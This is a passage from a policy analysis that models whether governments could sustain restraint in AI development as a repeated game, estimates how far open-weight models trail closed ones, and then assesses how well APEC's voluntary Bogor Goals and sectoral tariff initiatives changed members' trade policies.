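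Suppose A and B make the choice every month. Each holds back until it finds the other racing, and then races for good. Let d be the weight a government gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's, so that a payoff two months away counts for d². A government that keeps the agreement gets 3 every month, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in all. A government that cheats gets 5 a month until the other notices, k months later, and 1 a month after that. This is worth (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, or

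dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Months before the other government notices (k) | Smallest d that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

For the agreement to hold, governments must value payoffs at the time cheating is discovered at least half as much as payoffs today. Few governments are so impatient that they value next year's payoffs at less than half of this year's, so ordinary impatience would not break the agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for a year.

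But d also has to include the chance that the contest ends before anyone can punish cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is an 8 percent chance each month that this happens, because somebody wins or because AI changes the world so much that old threats no longer matter. Its d is then at most about 0.92. Restraint holds if others would notice cheating within eight months, but fails if noticing would take nine. A government that expects faster AI progress should assume a smaller d, so the people most worried about rapid progress should also be the least confident that repetition will sustain restraint.

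Secrecy makes k larger. A developer can train a model and use it internally for a long time without releasing it, and a foreign government would have to infer from other evidence that the training had happened. Verification under a binding treaty would also depend on how well inspectors could find such evidence.

A decisive lead undermines cooperation more than secrecy does. In the example, the cheater drops to 1 a month once the other government starts racing too. If its head start instead gives it a permanent advantage and it keeps getting 2 a month, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 2/3, and with a three-month delay d has to be at least 0.87. If the cheater keeps getting 3 a month or more, no amount of patience is enough, because it does at least as well after discovery as it would have done by keeping its word. Longer secrecy probably also gives the cheater a bigger lead.

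Stein doubted that repeated interaction could do much to sustain cooperation in world politics, for reasons that fit AI rather well. States can disappear, so they cannot treat the game as endless, and the stakes are often so high that each will race for fear that the other will. The threat of retaliation has problems too. Guzman and Meyer observe that retaliation hurts the government that retaliates as well as its target. In the dilemma table, a government that answers racing with racing keeps getting 1, when it might persuade the cheater to return to an agreement worth 3. A cheater that expects this has less reason to fear retaliation.

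Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that governments that care a lot about the future are easier to hold to an agreement, but they also have more reason to haggle over its terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. They may hold out for years, and in AI the delay could do more harm than a somewhat worse deal.

Joint reviews under the voluntary method could shorten k a little by revealing what each country's developers are doing. But APEC's reviews relied on members' own reports and on interviews with officials, and a government that was secretly racing would not mention it in either.

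### What one holdout costs

Some public goods are only as strong as their weakest contributor. Smallpox eradication was the classic example, because the virus could spread again from a single country that failed to vaccinate. AI safeguards are somewhat similar. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

How much a holdout matters depends on how far it trails the leaders, and researchers' estimates of that gap vary with what they measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each downloadable model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days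 when its weights came out a month earlier, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better downloadable model. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is larger.

The research group Epoch AI found that downloadable models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. The gap was wider on hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, about six to seven months behind the closed leaders.

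If every leading closed developer adopted strict safeguards and one capable developer kept publishing weights, the safeguards would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by roughly three to seven months. The delay is useful if defenders use the time. It may be just long enough to fix the flaws that a new model can find, though fixing them is not always enough. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying repairs that had not yet reached users. If open models stay as far behind closed ones at hacking as they are now, a model that anyone can download should be able to break into AISI's Zero Energy network some time in the first half of 2027.

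A holdout does almost no harm to a shared testing scheme, because other governments can test a published model without its maker's help, as Britain and America did with Kimi K3. With safeguards, a holdout shortens the period of protection. With a limit on development, the leaders can stop for roughly as long as their lead before the holdout catches up. On Raschka's figures, a general pause by the closed American developers would use up their lead over Kimi in about three months if the Chinese developer kept up its pace. It might well slow down, since trailing developers learn a lot from the leaders' releases and would have less to copy during a pause.

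A limit on development needs far fewer participants than a safeguard does. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. Most APEC members could not train a frontier model, so they would give up nothing by promising not to. An agreement between the United States and China, which would both have to give something up, could achieve most of what a global one would. Stein's analysis allows for lopsided arrangements like this, in which only the parties tempted to break the agreement accept real constraints and the others need only reassurance.

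The holdout can also be a domestic company. Ergo is an American model, and its weights came out on 1 December, so a government that committed to strict safeguards would have to decide what to do about companies at home that publish their models.

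## Whether the Bogor Goals changed what governments did

Trade should be an easy case for concerted unilateralism, since a government that cuts its own tariffs can gain even if nobody follows. APEC's members cut their average tariff by more than half in the 26 years between the Bogor Declaration and the final deadline. But many governments that never joined APEC did the same, so it is hard to tell how much of the cut was due to APEC.

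### What members had achieved by 2010 and 2020

APEC (2010) assessed the five industrialised members, whose deadline came first, together with the eight developing members that had volunteered. It found that their average tariff had fallen from 8.2 percent in 1996 to 5.4 percent in 2008, and that half of their imports entered duty-free, up from 35 percent. But clothing and farm goods still faced average tariffs above 12 percent, and the leaders conceded in the statement the White House published that the thirteen had "some way to go".

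The industrialised members faced no penalty for missing their goal. Yamazawa wrote on Asia Pathways, the Asian Development Bank Institute's blog, that the first question he was asked at a seminar in January 2013 was whether they had been penalised. "Of course they have not," he answered. Nobody within APEC had even raised the matter.

For the 2020 deadline, six staff members of APEC's Policy Support Unit wrote *Final Review of APEC's Progress Towards the Bogor Goals* (Kuriyama, Sangaraju and colleagues, 2020) for the senior officials who manage APEC's work. The table gives the review's main tariff figures, which are simple averages of the standard rate a country charges on goods from any WTO member that has no special deal with it.

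| | 1994 | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tariff, all members | 13.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Industrialised members | 7.7% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Developing members | 15.8% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Farm goods | 19.1% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Other goods | 13.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Share of products with no tariff | 24.9% | 45.5% | 48.5% |

Tariffs on farm goods fell by about 40 percent and on other goods by nearly 70 percent. Almost all of the progress came before 2010.

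The 1994 column makes the Bogor Goals look somewhat better than they should. For thirteen of the 21 members, the "1994" rate is from a year between 1989 and 1993, so any cuts made between then and the Bogor summit in November 1994 count as progress since Bogor. The regional average also hides how uneven the cuts were. Thailand cut its average rate from 48.9 percent to 10.2 percent, China by 27.9 percentage points and Papua New Guinea by 16.1. Those three members account for about 45 percent of the fall in APEC's average, and Thailand's starting figure is one of the thirteen early ones.

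Simple averages can also mislead because they give each line of the tariff schedule the same weight, however little trade passes through it. South Korea's average farm tariff rose partly because a new international classification split one category of cereal, with a tariff of 800.3 percent, into four with the same tariff.

Kuriyama and colleagues worked for the organisation whose members they were assessing, and used the members' own plans and fact sheets alongside outside data. They thanked officials for comments and said the views were their own. They named the three members with the largest cuts but referred to the member whose average rose over the whole period only as "one economy". The 2010 assessment gave even less detail about individual members. Yamazawa pointed out in *Has APEC Achieved Its Mid-term Bogor Target?* (2010) that officials had judged the thirteen as a group, not individually.

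The final review also interpreted "free and open trade" modestly. *Towards an Assessment of APEC Trade Liberalization and Facilitation* (2015), a chapter first printed in 2003, notes that the phrase could mean zero tariffs or merely very low ones, such as 0 to 5 percent. Only Hong Kong and Singapore had met the stricter definition for tariffs by 2019. About 65 percent of tariff lines met the looser one in 2018, up from 38 percent in 1994. Kuriyama and colleagues wrote that the goals never required governments to eliminate barriers, only to reduce them further. By that standard a government could hardly fail, since any cut would count.

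### Barriers other than tariffs

Governments that cut tariffs can protect their industries in other ways. The most common one in the WTO's records is the anti-dumping duty, an extra charge on imports that a government judges to be unfairly cheap. APEC members had 445 of these measures in force in 2000, 602 in 2010 and 935 in 2019. Duties to offset foreign subsidies rose from 59 to 181. These counts cast doubt on the thirteen governments' 2010 fact sheets, which suggested that they made little use of non-tariff measures except for health, safety, security and environmental reasons. But WTO law allows both kinds of duty, and some of the increase may reflect more trade or more dumping, so the counts do not prove that members were replacing tariffs with them.

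A broader database, Global Trade Alert, listed 5,772 measures in force in the APEC region at the end of 2019, of which 4,541 hindered trade. Many were grants and cheap loans to local firms, which do not appear in tariff schedules. ABAC's *Non-tariff measures affecting agri-food trade in the APEC region* (2026) reports that 96.1 percent of food trade between members faces at least one non-tariff measure. Food safety rules count as non-tariff measures, so the figure would be high even if governments had no wish to protect farmers. But products face an average of 17 measures each, which means a lot of paperwork for exporters.

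The rest of the final review is mixed. Members opened their services markets further, mostly through trade agreements but also through their own reforms, though air transport, courier, legal and accounting services remained fairly closed. Members relaxed their rules on foreign investment from 1997 to 2010. After that, developing members kept relaxing theirs, while industrialised members, which had started out more open, tightened theirs slightly. Members also adopted more and more restrictions on sending data across borders, a kind of barrier that hardly existed when the leaders met at Bogor.

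In 1998 and 2010 Yamazawa scored each member on each area of the Osaka agenda, which officials would not do, and drew the results as radar charts that made each government's weak spots easy to see. His 2010 scores showed that the thirteen assessed members differed greatly and that the other eight had achieved much less. He repeated the scoring in 2012 with the economists Toshihiro Atsumi and Hikari Ishido. Yamazawa reported steady progress on standards, customs procedures and business travel, limited progress on tariffs and investment, and poor progress on services and non-tariff measures.

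He blamed the WTO's Doha Round, which governments began in 2001 and failed to finish, for the slow progress on tariffs and investment. This explanation is awkward for a supporter of the voluntary method. If members cut tariffs because of their promises to one another, the failure of a separate, binding negotiation should not have slowed them much.

### How much would have happened anyway

APEC's official claims about its own influence varied. In November 2010, member governments wrote in their assessment that the Bogor Goals "had a direct and immediate impact on trade and investment policy". The same month, Philip Gaetjens, director of the APEC Policy Support Unit, was more cautious in his foreword to the unit's *Progressing towards the APEC Bogor Goals* (2010). He wrote, "There is no claim that the Bogor Goals were fully responsible", but thought that they had inspired and contributed to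 the results. Judging the goals' effect requires examining the other causes too.

Just before the Bogor summit, WTO members agreed in the Uruguay Round to cut their tariffs, mostly in five annual stages ending on 1 January 1999. These cuts probably explain most of the fall in tariffs among APEC's industrialised members, since Lloyd found that the United States, Japan and Canada offered nothing beyond their WTO commitments in their 1998 plans.

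The Uruguay Round explains less of the fall in tariffs among APEC's developing members than among its developed ones. The 40 percent average cut that newspapers reported was a share of the existing tariff, so it would take only two percentage points off a 5 percent tariff. *Market Access Advances and Retreats* measured the round's cuts as a share of the price that buyers pay, and found that they averaged 1 percent in developed economies and 2.3 percent in developing ones. The average tariff of APEC's developing members fell by more than nine points between 1994 and 2010. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for the round to account for most of that fall.

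At the APEC summit in Osaka in November 1995, President Jiang Zemin announced that China would cut its average tariff by at least 30 percent, and the cut took effect the following April. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that APEC changed what a government did. The summit gave Jiang an occasion and an audience for the announcement, and no treaty required China to act. But China was also negotiating to join the WTO and needed the consent of the United States, which was watching. China might well have made the same cut without APEC, perhaps announcing it in Geneva.

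APEC members had 21 trade agreements between small groups of countries in force in 1994 and 170 in 2018. The share of their exports that went to partners in these agreements rose from 23 percent to 53 percent by 2019. The agreements cannot directly explain the figures in the table, because they lower tariffs only for partners and don't change the standard rate. But they help explain why the thirteen members assessed in 2010 were collecting so little tariff revenue. It fell from 4.3 percent of the value of their imports in 1996 to 1.2 percent in 2009, although their standard rates averaged more than 5 percent. (Revenue understates protection, since a tariff high enough to keep a product out raises no money.) The agreements are binding and mostly reciprocal, the kind Lincoln and Flamm had wanted APEC's members to negotiate.

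**Reforms that governments wanted anyway.** This cause is the hardest to separate from APEC, because peer pressure is supposed to work by making governments want reform. *Unilateral Tariff Reduction* (2007) quotes the journalist Moisés Naím, who reported a World Bank estimate for 1983 to 2003. It found that governments made 66 percent of tariff cuts on their own initiative, 25 percent because of multilateral negotiations and 10 percent through regional agreements. Naím described these as shares of all tariff cuts in the world, but the estimate is for developing countries, which lowered their average tariffs by about 14 percentage points without a treaty requiring it.

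This kind of estimate separates only the tariff cuts that treaties required from those they did not. A cut counts as unilateral whether a minister made it to satisfy the International Monetary Fund or to have something to announce at an APEC summit. So APEC could deserve credit for anything from almost none of the 66 percent to a good deal of it.

There are good reasons to think the Bogor Goals had only a small effect, since governments had strong motives of their own to cut tariffs. Baldwin (2010) emphasises supply chains in *Unilateral tariff liberalisation*. If a country's factories start making gears for a Japanese bicycle company, they draw workers and money away from local firms that make whole bicycles. Those firms become less competitive, and keeping them in business takes an ever more costly tariff. Baldwin argues that joining foreign supply chains therefore undermines the older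 strategy of sheltering a home industry until it can compete. This would have happened in East Asia even without the Bogor summit.

### Members, non-members and the timing of the cuts

In 2010, officials compared the thirteen members' average tariff of 5.4 percent with a world average of 10.4 percent. That gap is weak evidence of APEC's influence, because several East Asian members had fairly low tariffs long before APEC existed. A better test is whether members cut tariffs more than similar countries outside APEC.

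Many countries outside APEC also made large tariff cuts. In the mid-1980s the average tariff in every major Latin American economy was above 20 percent, and in many it was above 40. By the 2000s most were around 10 percent, though of these countries only Mexico, Chile and Peru had joined APEC. India, which has never been a member, also launched large trade reforms in these years. Whatever led Brazil and India to cut their tariffs probably also influenced APEC members such as Thailand and Indonesia.

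The timing of the tariff cuts gives another rough test. The Policy Support Unit put the region's average tariff at 16.9 percent in 1989, before the Bogor Goals, 10.8 percent in 1996, the last year before the first Individual Action Plans took effect, and 6.6 percent in 2008. About six of the ten percentage points of cuts therefore came before members had any plans to carry out. The average fell by roughly 6 percent of its level each year before 1997 and 4 percent each year afterwards. The 1996 figure includes six members' rates from 1997 to 1999, which makes the early fall look larger than it was, and the Bogor summit itself may have prompted some of the cuts in 1995 and 1996. Even so, these figures show little sign that the plans and peer reviews sped up the cuts.

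If the deadlines had mattered, governments should also have cut tariffs faster as the deadlines approached. Developing members had until 2020, but their average tariff fell only from 6.5 percent in 2010 to 5.9 percent in 2019. Kuriyama and colleagues thought a slowdown natural because tariffs were already low. That explanation is reasonable for manufactured goods, but the region's average tariff on farm goods was still 11.8 percent in 2010 and 11.6 percent in 2019. Gary Hawke, a New Zealand economic historian and sympathetic observer of APEC, suggested in Japan Spotlight's *After Bogor, Whither?* (2010) that the United States may have accepted the goals simply because 2010 was a long way off.

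A proper statistical test would match members with non-members that started with similar tariffs and incomes, and control for WTO entry, IMF loan conditions and how far each country had joined foreign supply chains. The results could still be biased because governments chose whether to join APEC, and those already inclined to open their markets were more likely to want to. Members might therefore have cut tariffs more than non-members even if membership had no effect. The test could also easily miss a modest effect, because APEC has only 21 members and several joined late.

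### The defenders' reply

Hawke expected sceptics to say that governments had done most of their liberalising through the WTO or by their own decision. He thought this reasonable but replied that APEC had helped bring about the policies that later became WTO commitments or unilateral decisions. He said the same objection would make the WTO look unimportant, because it mostly records cuts that governments have already made. He compared APEC to Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members know what they should do and that only they can do it, but find it useful to meet others with the same problem.

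Hawke's reply depends on the gap between the *applied* rate, which customs officers actually charge, and the *bound* rate, the government's WTO ceiling.

Suppose a country has a tariff ceiling of 40 percent on bicycles but charges only 20. After an APEC meeting, its government cuts the tariff to 10. Some years later, in a WTO round, it agrees to lower the ceiling to 15. Someone reading only the treaty would think the government gave up 25 points of protection under a binding agreement. But bicycle prices fell years earlier, when the government cut the tariff, and the new ceiling did not change them.

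Countries did cut tariffs voluntarily and later bind those cuts in the Uruguay Round, and they did so on a large scale. *Market Access Advances and Retreats* gives figures for how much of their recent voluntary cuts several countries bound. Hawke is therefore right about the order of events, and not every WTO commitment can be credited to the WTO.

But the order of events does not show that APEC prompted the first step. Developing countries everywhere, including those outside APEC, were cutting tariffs first and binding them later. Hawke's argument defends APEC against the charge that the WTO was responsible for the cuts. It is much weaker against the charge that governments would have made them anyway. His own comparison to Alcoholics Anonymous partly supports that charge, since people who join have usually already decided to stop drinking.

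The Bogor Goals plausibly had some effect. APEC gave ministers a target date to cite at home, and China's announcement at Osaka shows that leaders liked to come to meetings with something to offer. But in thirty years of tariff figures, the effect is too small to separate from other influences, and tariffs fell most slowly in the later years, when the reviews were most thorough. The tariff record gives at best weak support to the premise that publishing and reviewing plans changes what governments do.

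### When tariffs went back up

A ceiling of 15 percent also means that the government can lawfully raise its tariff from 10 percent to 15, but no longer to 40. An increase within that limit breaks no WTO rule, but it does go against APEC's standstill principle.

Members mostly kept to the standstill for a long time. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, Australia, Canada, Malaysia and Mexico lowered some of their import duties. Five members' average tariffs rose by between 0.2 and 1.85 points from 2010 to 2019, and some of that rise came from reclassification like Korea's. When the pandemic came in 2020, 15 of the 16 recorded changes to members' import tariffs were cuts or suspensions, mainly on medical goods. Members restricted exports of medical supplies and food at first, but dropped many of those restrictions within months. It is uncertain how much of this restraint was due to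 the standstill, because most of these economies depended on imported parts and their governments had little reason to tax them.

The United States broke the pattern in 2018. It put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium from most countries, including several fellow APEC members, and then added duties of up to 25 percent on most Chinese imports. China retaliated, and within two years the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from about 3 percent to about 20 percent. When APEC's leaders met in Papua New Guinea that November, they failed for the first time to agree on a joint declaration, largely because the American and Chinese delegations could not agree on its wording about trade. APEC was supposed to supply peer pressure, but its leaders issued no joint statement on the largest breach of its principles.

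None of this appears in the final review's headline figures. Kuriyama and colleagues measured the standard tariff rate, and the new duties were surcharges on top of it, so the industrialised members' average was 3.2 percent in 2019, even during a trade war.

The United States was already bound by WTO tariff ceilings. These are very low, barely above the rates it normally charges, so the new duties exceeded them at once. In September 2020 a WTO panel found that the tariffs on China broke both the ceilings and the rule against discrimination. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The case has not progressed since.

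In April 2025 the United States went much further. It announced a tariff of at least 10 percent on almost all imports, with higher rates for many countries, and its duties on Chinese goods briefly reached 145 percent. The new tariffs also hit South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Chile and Peru, even though all five had binding free trade agreements with the United States. By August, according to Scoop's *From Trade Gains To AI Dividends*, uncertainty over trade policy had fallen from its peak but was still well above historical norms.

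Domestic law did limit the tariffs. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law President Trump had used to impose many of them did not allow them. Within days the administration imposed a temporary tariff on most imports under another law.

Some APEC members answered the threats with concessions. In July 2025 Indonesia, facing an American tariff of 32 percent, agreed to drop nearly all its tariffs on American goods in return for a rate of 19 percent. For those goods, the cut was bigger than Indonesia had made in the decade before the Bogor deadline. It was also the opposite of what the leaders had agreed at Bogor, because Indonesia made it under threat and left out goods from its other trading partners.

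## Where voluntary action worked and failed inside APEC

APEC's effect on average tariffs is hard to isolate because many other factors were lowering them at the same time. Comparing subjects within APEC avoids part of this problem. Mostly the same governments used the voluntary method on customs forms, business travel, privacy and wood tariffs, so if it worked for one and failed for another, the subject probably explains the difference.

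### Customs, standards and the travel card

PECC named three areas in which APEC had made substantial progress by 2005: customs procedures, the adoption of international standards, and business travel. In all three, governments made trade cheaper without taking protection away from any industry.

A government that replaces paper customs forms with an electronic system benefits even if its neighbours keep theirs, because its own factories get imported parts sooner. APEC's leaders set a numerical target for such reforms, which they had not done for tariffs at Bogor. In 2001 they aimed to cut the cost of trade transactions by 5 percent within five years, and they later aimed for another 5 percent cut by 2010. APEC estimated that members met the second target and saved businesses about $59 billion. Later results were weaker. APEC (2014) reported encouraging progress on the time goods take to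 cross borders, but very modest progress or setbacks on the cost. Governments eventually turned to a treaty as well, the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which has been in force since 2017 and obliges members to carry out many of the same customs reforms.

A government that adopts an international standard similarly helps its own exporters. A bicycle maker whose brakes meet the standard, for example, can sell in every country that uses it. But the WTO also requires members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so APEC deserves only some of the credit for their adoption. APEC's 2014 assessment was as lukewarm about standards as about customs costs.

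The business travel card is the clearest success. Australia, South Korea and the Philippines began it as a trial in 1997, and all 21 members now take part. A business traveller applies once, and each government that approves the application allows short visits without a separate visa. The United States and Canada offer holders only faster airport lanes, not visa-free entry. *APEC 2020* (Panennungi 2013) reports that business mobility ranked first of eight areas in scores Yamazawa published in 2012. No treaty required the card, and it probably would not exist without APEC. But each government can still refuse any applicant, so it gives up very little. PECC thought the card would be much more useful if some members implemented it better.

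### Arrangements that few members joined

Under a mutual recognition agreement, a country accepts test results from approved foreign laboratories, so a telephone tested in Seoul does not need testing again in Sydney. The leaders at Osaka wanted a model agreement for telecommunications equipment by the end of 1997, and ministers endorsed one in 1998. Yet in 2005 PECC called both the number of such agreements and the number of participating members disappointing. Governments have to trust the foreign laboratories whose tests they accept, and a poorer country may have no laboratory that others would approve. Its manufacturers would gain nothing from the agreement, while their foreign competitors got easier access to its market.

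APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which the leaders endorsed in 2011, also attracted only a minority of members. Governments choose whether to join, and companies in participating countries choose whether to apply. An approved certifier checks how an applicant handles personal data. If a certified company later breaks its promises, the national privacy regulator can act under domestic law, so the voluntary promises are enforceable without a treaty. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Vipvape, a maker of hand-held vaporisers, for falsely claiming to be certified.

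But only nine of the 21 members joined, and in the first decade the certified companies numbered in the dozens, most of them American. A certified company still had to obey each country's own privacy law, so certification saved it little trouble. Some governments had no regulator able to enforce the rules, and others, such as China, wanted more control over data leaving the country. In 2022 seven of the participants set up a separate forum outside APEC so that other countries could join. Inside APEC, members that had not joined the system still had a say in how it developed.

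### The agreement that APEC tried to copy

APEC's biggest success on tariffs was an agreement that its members signed outside APEC. In 1996 the United States proposed abolishing tariffs on computers, semiconductors and telecommunications equipment. By September, Japan, the European Union and Canada supported the proposal. Together with the United States, they accounted for about two thirds of world trade in these goods.

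*The Political Process of APEC Early Voluntary Sectoral Liberalisation* (Okamoto 2000) describes how APEC's developing members reacted. Malaysia wanted flexibility over products and dates, and the Philippines said it could not go below its minimum tariff of 3 percent. Taiwanese manufacturers did not want to lose their protection unless competitors in South Korea, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines lost theirs too. APEC's trade ministers met in Manila in November and could not agree on how far or how fast to cut. Two days later, at nearby Subic, the leaders called for an agreement at the WTO that would "substantially eliminate" the tariffs by 2000, with some flexibility.

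Less than a month after that, 29 governments, nine of them APEC members, signed the Information Technology Agreement at a WTO conference in Singapore. The tariff cuts would start only once participants accounted for about 90 percent of world trade in the products. The cuts benefited all WTO members, but the threshold dealt with free-riding by leaving hardly any large producer outside. Participants then removed the tariffs in equal stages by January 2000, with extensions for some products to as late as 2005, and the cuts became part of their WTO obligations.

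APEC seems to have helped the agreement along, though it did not start it or make it binding. When ministers left Manila, only eight of APEC's 18 members were ready to sign, and Malaysia was one of four that said they would never join, according to *USTR Barshefsky Briefs on APEC Ministerial Outcomes* (1998), the transcript of a press briefing by US Trade Representative Charlene Barshefsky. Malaysia joined within months. Barshefsky called APEC the catalyst. Malaysia was probably also worried about being left out once its competitors had signed.

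### How "voluntary" became disputed

At Subic the leaders also asked ministers to identify other sectors for "early voluntary liberalization", which led to a programme called Early Voluntary Sectoral Liberalisation (EVSL). In 1997 thirteen members made 62 nominations, which officials merged into 41 and ranked by how many members supported each. This procedure was good at finding products that many members wanted to export, but it gave little weight to how strongly an importer objected.

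In Vancouver that November, ministers chose 15 sectors and gave priority to nine: toys, fish, environmental goods, chemicals, forest products, gems and jewellery, energy equipment, medical equipment, and telecommunications testing. Chile and Mexico withdrew, which left 16 participants. Each sector's plan called for tariff cuts, simpler procedures and technical cooperation, except the telecommunications plan, which had no tariff cuts.

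The ministers wrote that each member "remains free to determine the sectoral initiatives in which it will participate". In the same city, the leaders wrote that liberalisation was voluntary but "propelled by commitments taken at the highest level". Japan relied on the ministers' sentence and assumed that it could choose which initiatives to join. The United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand relied on the leaders' sentence and argued that once the leaders had endorsed the programme, no member could take only the parts it liked.

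The members that wanted a single package had the stronger position in 1998. Officials appointed the keenest sponsor of each sector to chair its working group, so Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States held five of the eight posts in the sectors with tariff cuts. A Japanese trade official told Okamoto that these chairs left objections out of their reports. In June, at Kuching in Malaysia, the trade ministers' chair said that participation in all nine sectors and all three kinds of measure was essential to a balance of interests. Governments with difficulties, especially in developing countries, could have more time. ABAC also said that flexibility should mean slower tariff cuts, "not opting out of sectors". Japan would take part in procedures and cooperation on fish and wood, but would not cut the tariffs.

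Barshefsky explained that the others would not go ahead without Japan because fish and wood offered the main benefits to Indonesia, Thailand and New Zealand. If Japan withheld those sectors, these countries would be cutting tariffs for nothing in return. Shortly before the final meeting, in *Barshefsky 11/13 Briefing on APEC Trade Issues* (1998), she ruled out token moves by Japan in the two sectors. By then the programme had become a reciprocal bargain. Sutton argues that members were so eager for an agreement that they ignored APEC's own rules of voluntarism and consensus.

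The United States could not have carried out the package voluntarily either. Barshefsky told reporters that American law did not let her government cut tariffs on its own, and that it needed a binding agreement among enough countries. When one reporter said people in Asia had thought the United States would go ahead if Japan agreed, Barshefsky replied that she had made the position clear a year earlier.

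### Why Japan refused

Japan's agriculture ministry controlled policy on fish and forests, and the trade and foreign ministries could not overrule it. Since the Uruguay Round, its policy had been to concede nothing beyond what Japan had promised there. It accepted the programme in 1997 because it believed Japan could stay out of the tariff cuts. The day before the Vancouver meeting opened, officials assured the fishing cooperatives that a voluntary scheme would not affect them.

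When the package took shape, the fishing and forestry lobbies organised against it, along with politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. Prime Minister Keizo Obuchi, whose approval rating was 21 percent in November 1998, was too weak to resist them. Japan was also in recession and, according to the trade news bulletin SUNS (1998), cited growing unemployment as a reason for refusing. A new WTO round was due soon, which gave Japan a reason to save its concessions for those negotiations.

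*Trade stance could trigger Asia-Pacific collapse, U.S. official warns* (The Japan Times, 1998) reported a US official's claim that every member except Japan had agreed to proceed on wood and fish. But SUNS reported that developing countries led by Malaysia were insisting that the process was voluntary and that nobody should face pressure to commit. China and Taiwan also had doubts and did not make their positions clear. Several Asian governments needed loans from the International Monetary Fund during the financial crisis and may have preferred to let Japan do the arguing. Barshefsky, however, said that three Southeast Asian governments improved their offers after Japan had lobbied them to withdraw.

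The package also faced an economic objection. Australia's Productivity Commission found that some of the proposals could cause significant losses, because they cut tariffs on materials while leaving higher ones on the finished goods. Suppose a bicycle sells for $100 abroad and contains $60 of parts, and a country charges a 10 percent tariff on both. A local assembler can sell the bicycle for $110, pays $66 for parts and keeps $44, which is 10 percent more than the $40 it would keep under free trade. If the government abolishes only the tariff on parts, the assembler keeps $50, or 25 percent more than under free trade. The tariff cut therefore gives the bicycle industry more protection and draws more workers into it.

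In Kuala Lumpur in November 1998, ministers gave up trying to agree on the tariff cuts and sent them to the WTO. They said this would not prejudice any member's position there, so they were asking the rest of the world to join a package they had not committed to themselves. Members could still cut tariffs alone, and Barshefsky expected Malaysia to start in January. The tariff plans for the other six sectors went to the WTO in 1999. That December the WTO's conference in Seattle ended without launching a new round, and nothing came of the package. By then ministers had identified 12 other measures, including a seminar on toy safety standards and a conference on gems and jewellery.

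The Information Technology Agreement had three advantages that EVSL lacked. Japan wanted it, the European Union was involved from the start, and governments knew that their competitors' cuts would be binding. EVSL copied the agreement's all-or-nothing terms, but APEC had no means of enforcement, so members faced the pressure of a trade negotiation without the assurance that others would make their cuts.

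### A second attempt, with environmental goods

At their 2011 meeting in Honolulu, APEC's leaders tried sectoral tariff cuts again on a smaller scale. They promised to draw up a list of environmental goods and reduce tariffs on them to 5 percent or less by the end of 2015. The list they endorsed in Vladivostok the next year has 54 product categories, including solar panels, wind turbines and bamboo flooring. Thirty-eight of them had already appeared on a combined list from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EVSL talks. This time each member's promise took account of its economic circumstances and was "without prejudice" to its position in the WTO, according to the text published by the Russian news agency TASS.

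For most members the promise was easy to keep. APEC (2012) calculated that the average tariff on these goods was already 2.9 percent. Malaysia's trade minister said bamboo flooring was the only item with a tariff above 5 percent (Eco-Business, *Apec ministers approve green tariff agreement*). He was presumably talking about Malaysia's own tariffs, because 16 of the 21 members had a tariff above 5 percent on at least one item. Four exceeded 5 percent on more than half the list, and at least one member charged 35 percent on some water heaters.

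All 21 members published plans, and APEC (2016) announced the conclusion of the initiative in January 2016, before every member had met the ceiling. Indonesia met it in early 2021, five years late, and became the nineteenth member to comply fully (APEC, 2021). In October 2021, *A Review of the APEC List of Environmental Goods* (Kuriyama, 2021) reported that Chile and Thailand were still above it. Chile charged a flat 6 percent on almost all goods and needed its Senate to pass a law, though its trade agreements had already brought the average tariff it actually applied down to about 1 percent. Thailand's tariffs were too high in three categories, and its finance ministry was considering a proposal.

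On these figures, 14 of the 16 governments that needed to act had done so by 2021, without a treaty. This is better evidence for the voluntary method than anything in the overall tariff record. Because the leaders had set a number, a date and a list of products, anyone could check which governments were late, and APEC's own researcher named them.

This still does not prove that the pledge caused all the cuts. Russia, for example, joined the WTO in August 2012 and had to lower many tariffs anyway. Members also kept the right to reverse their cuts, since their WTO tariff ceilings on these goods averaged 12 percent when they made the pledge. Kuriyama found 223 discriminatory measures other than tariffs affecting the listed goods in May 2021, mostly subsidies and other help for exporters.

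The effect on trade is even less clear. World trade in the listed goods rose by a total of 6.4 percent between 2012 and 2019, compared with 1.9 percent for all goods. But it was already growing faster than trade in other goods before the pledge, at 15.5 percent a year from 2002 to 2011, compared with 11.5 percent. Both sets of figures are rough because the customs categories include products with no environmental use.

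### The conditions for voluntary progress

PECC's 2005 study set out six conditions under which members were likely to make significant voluntary progress. The table applies them to two successes and to Japan's refusal in 1998.

| Condition | Customs procedures | Environmental goods | Japan's wood and fish tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members need no reciprocity | Met, as reform pays at home | Mostly met, as most cuts were small | Not met |
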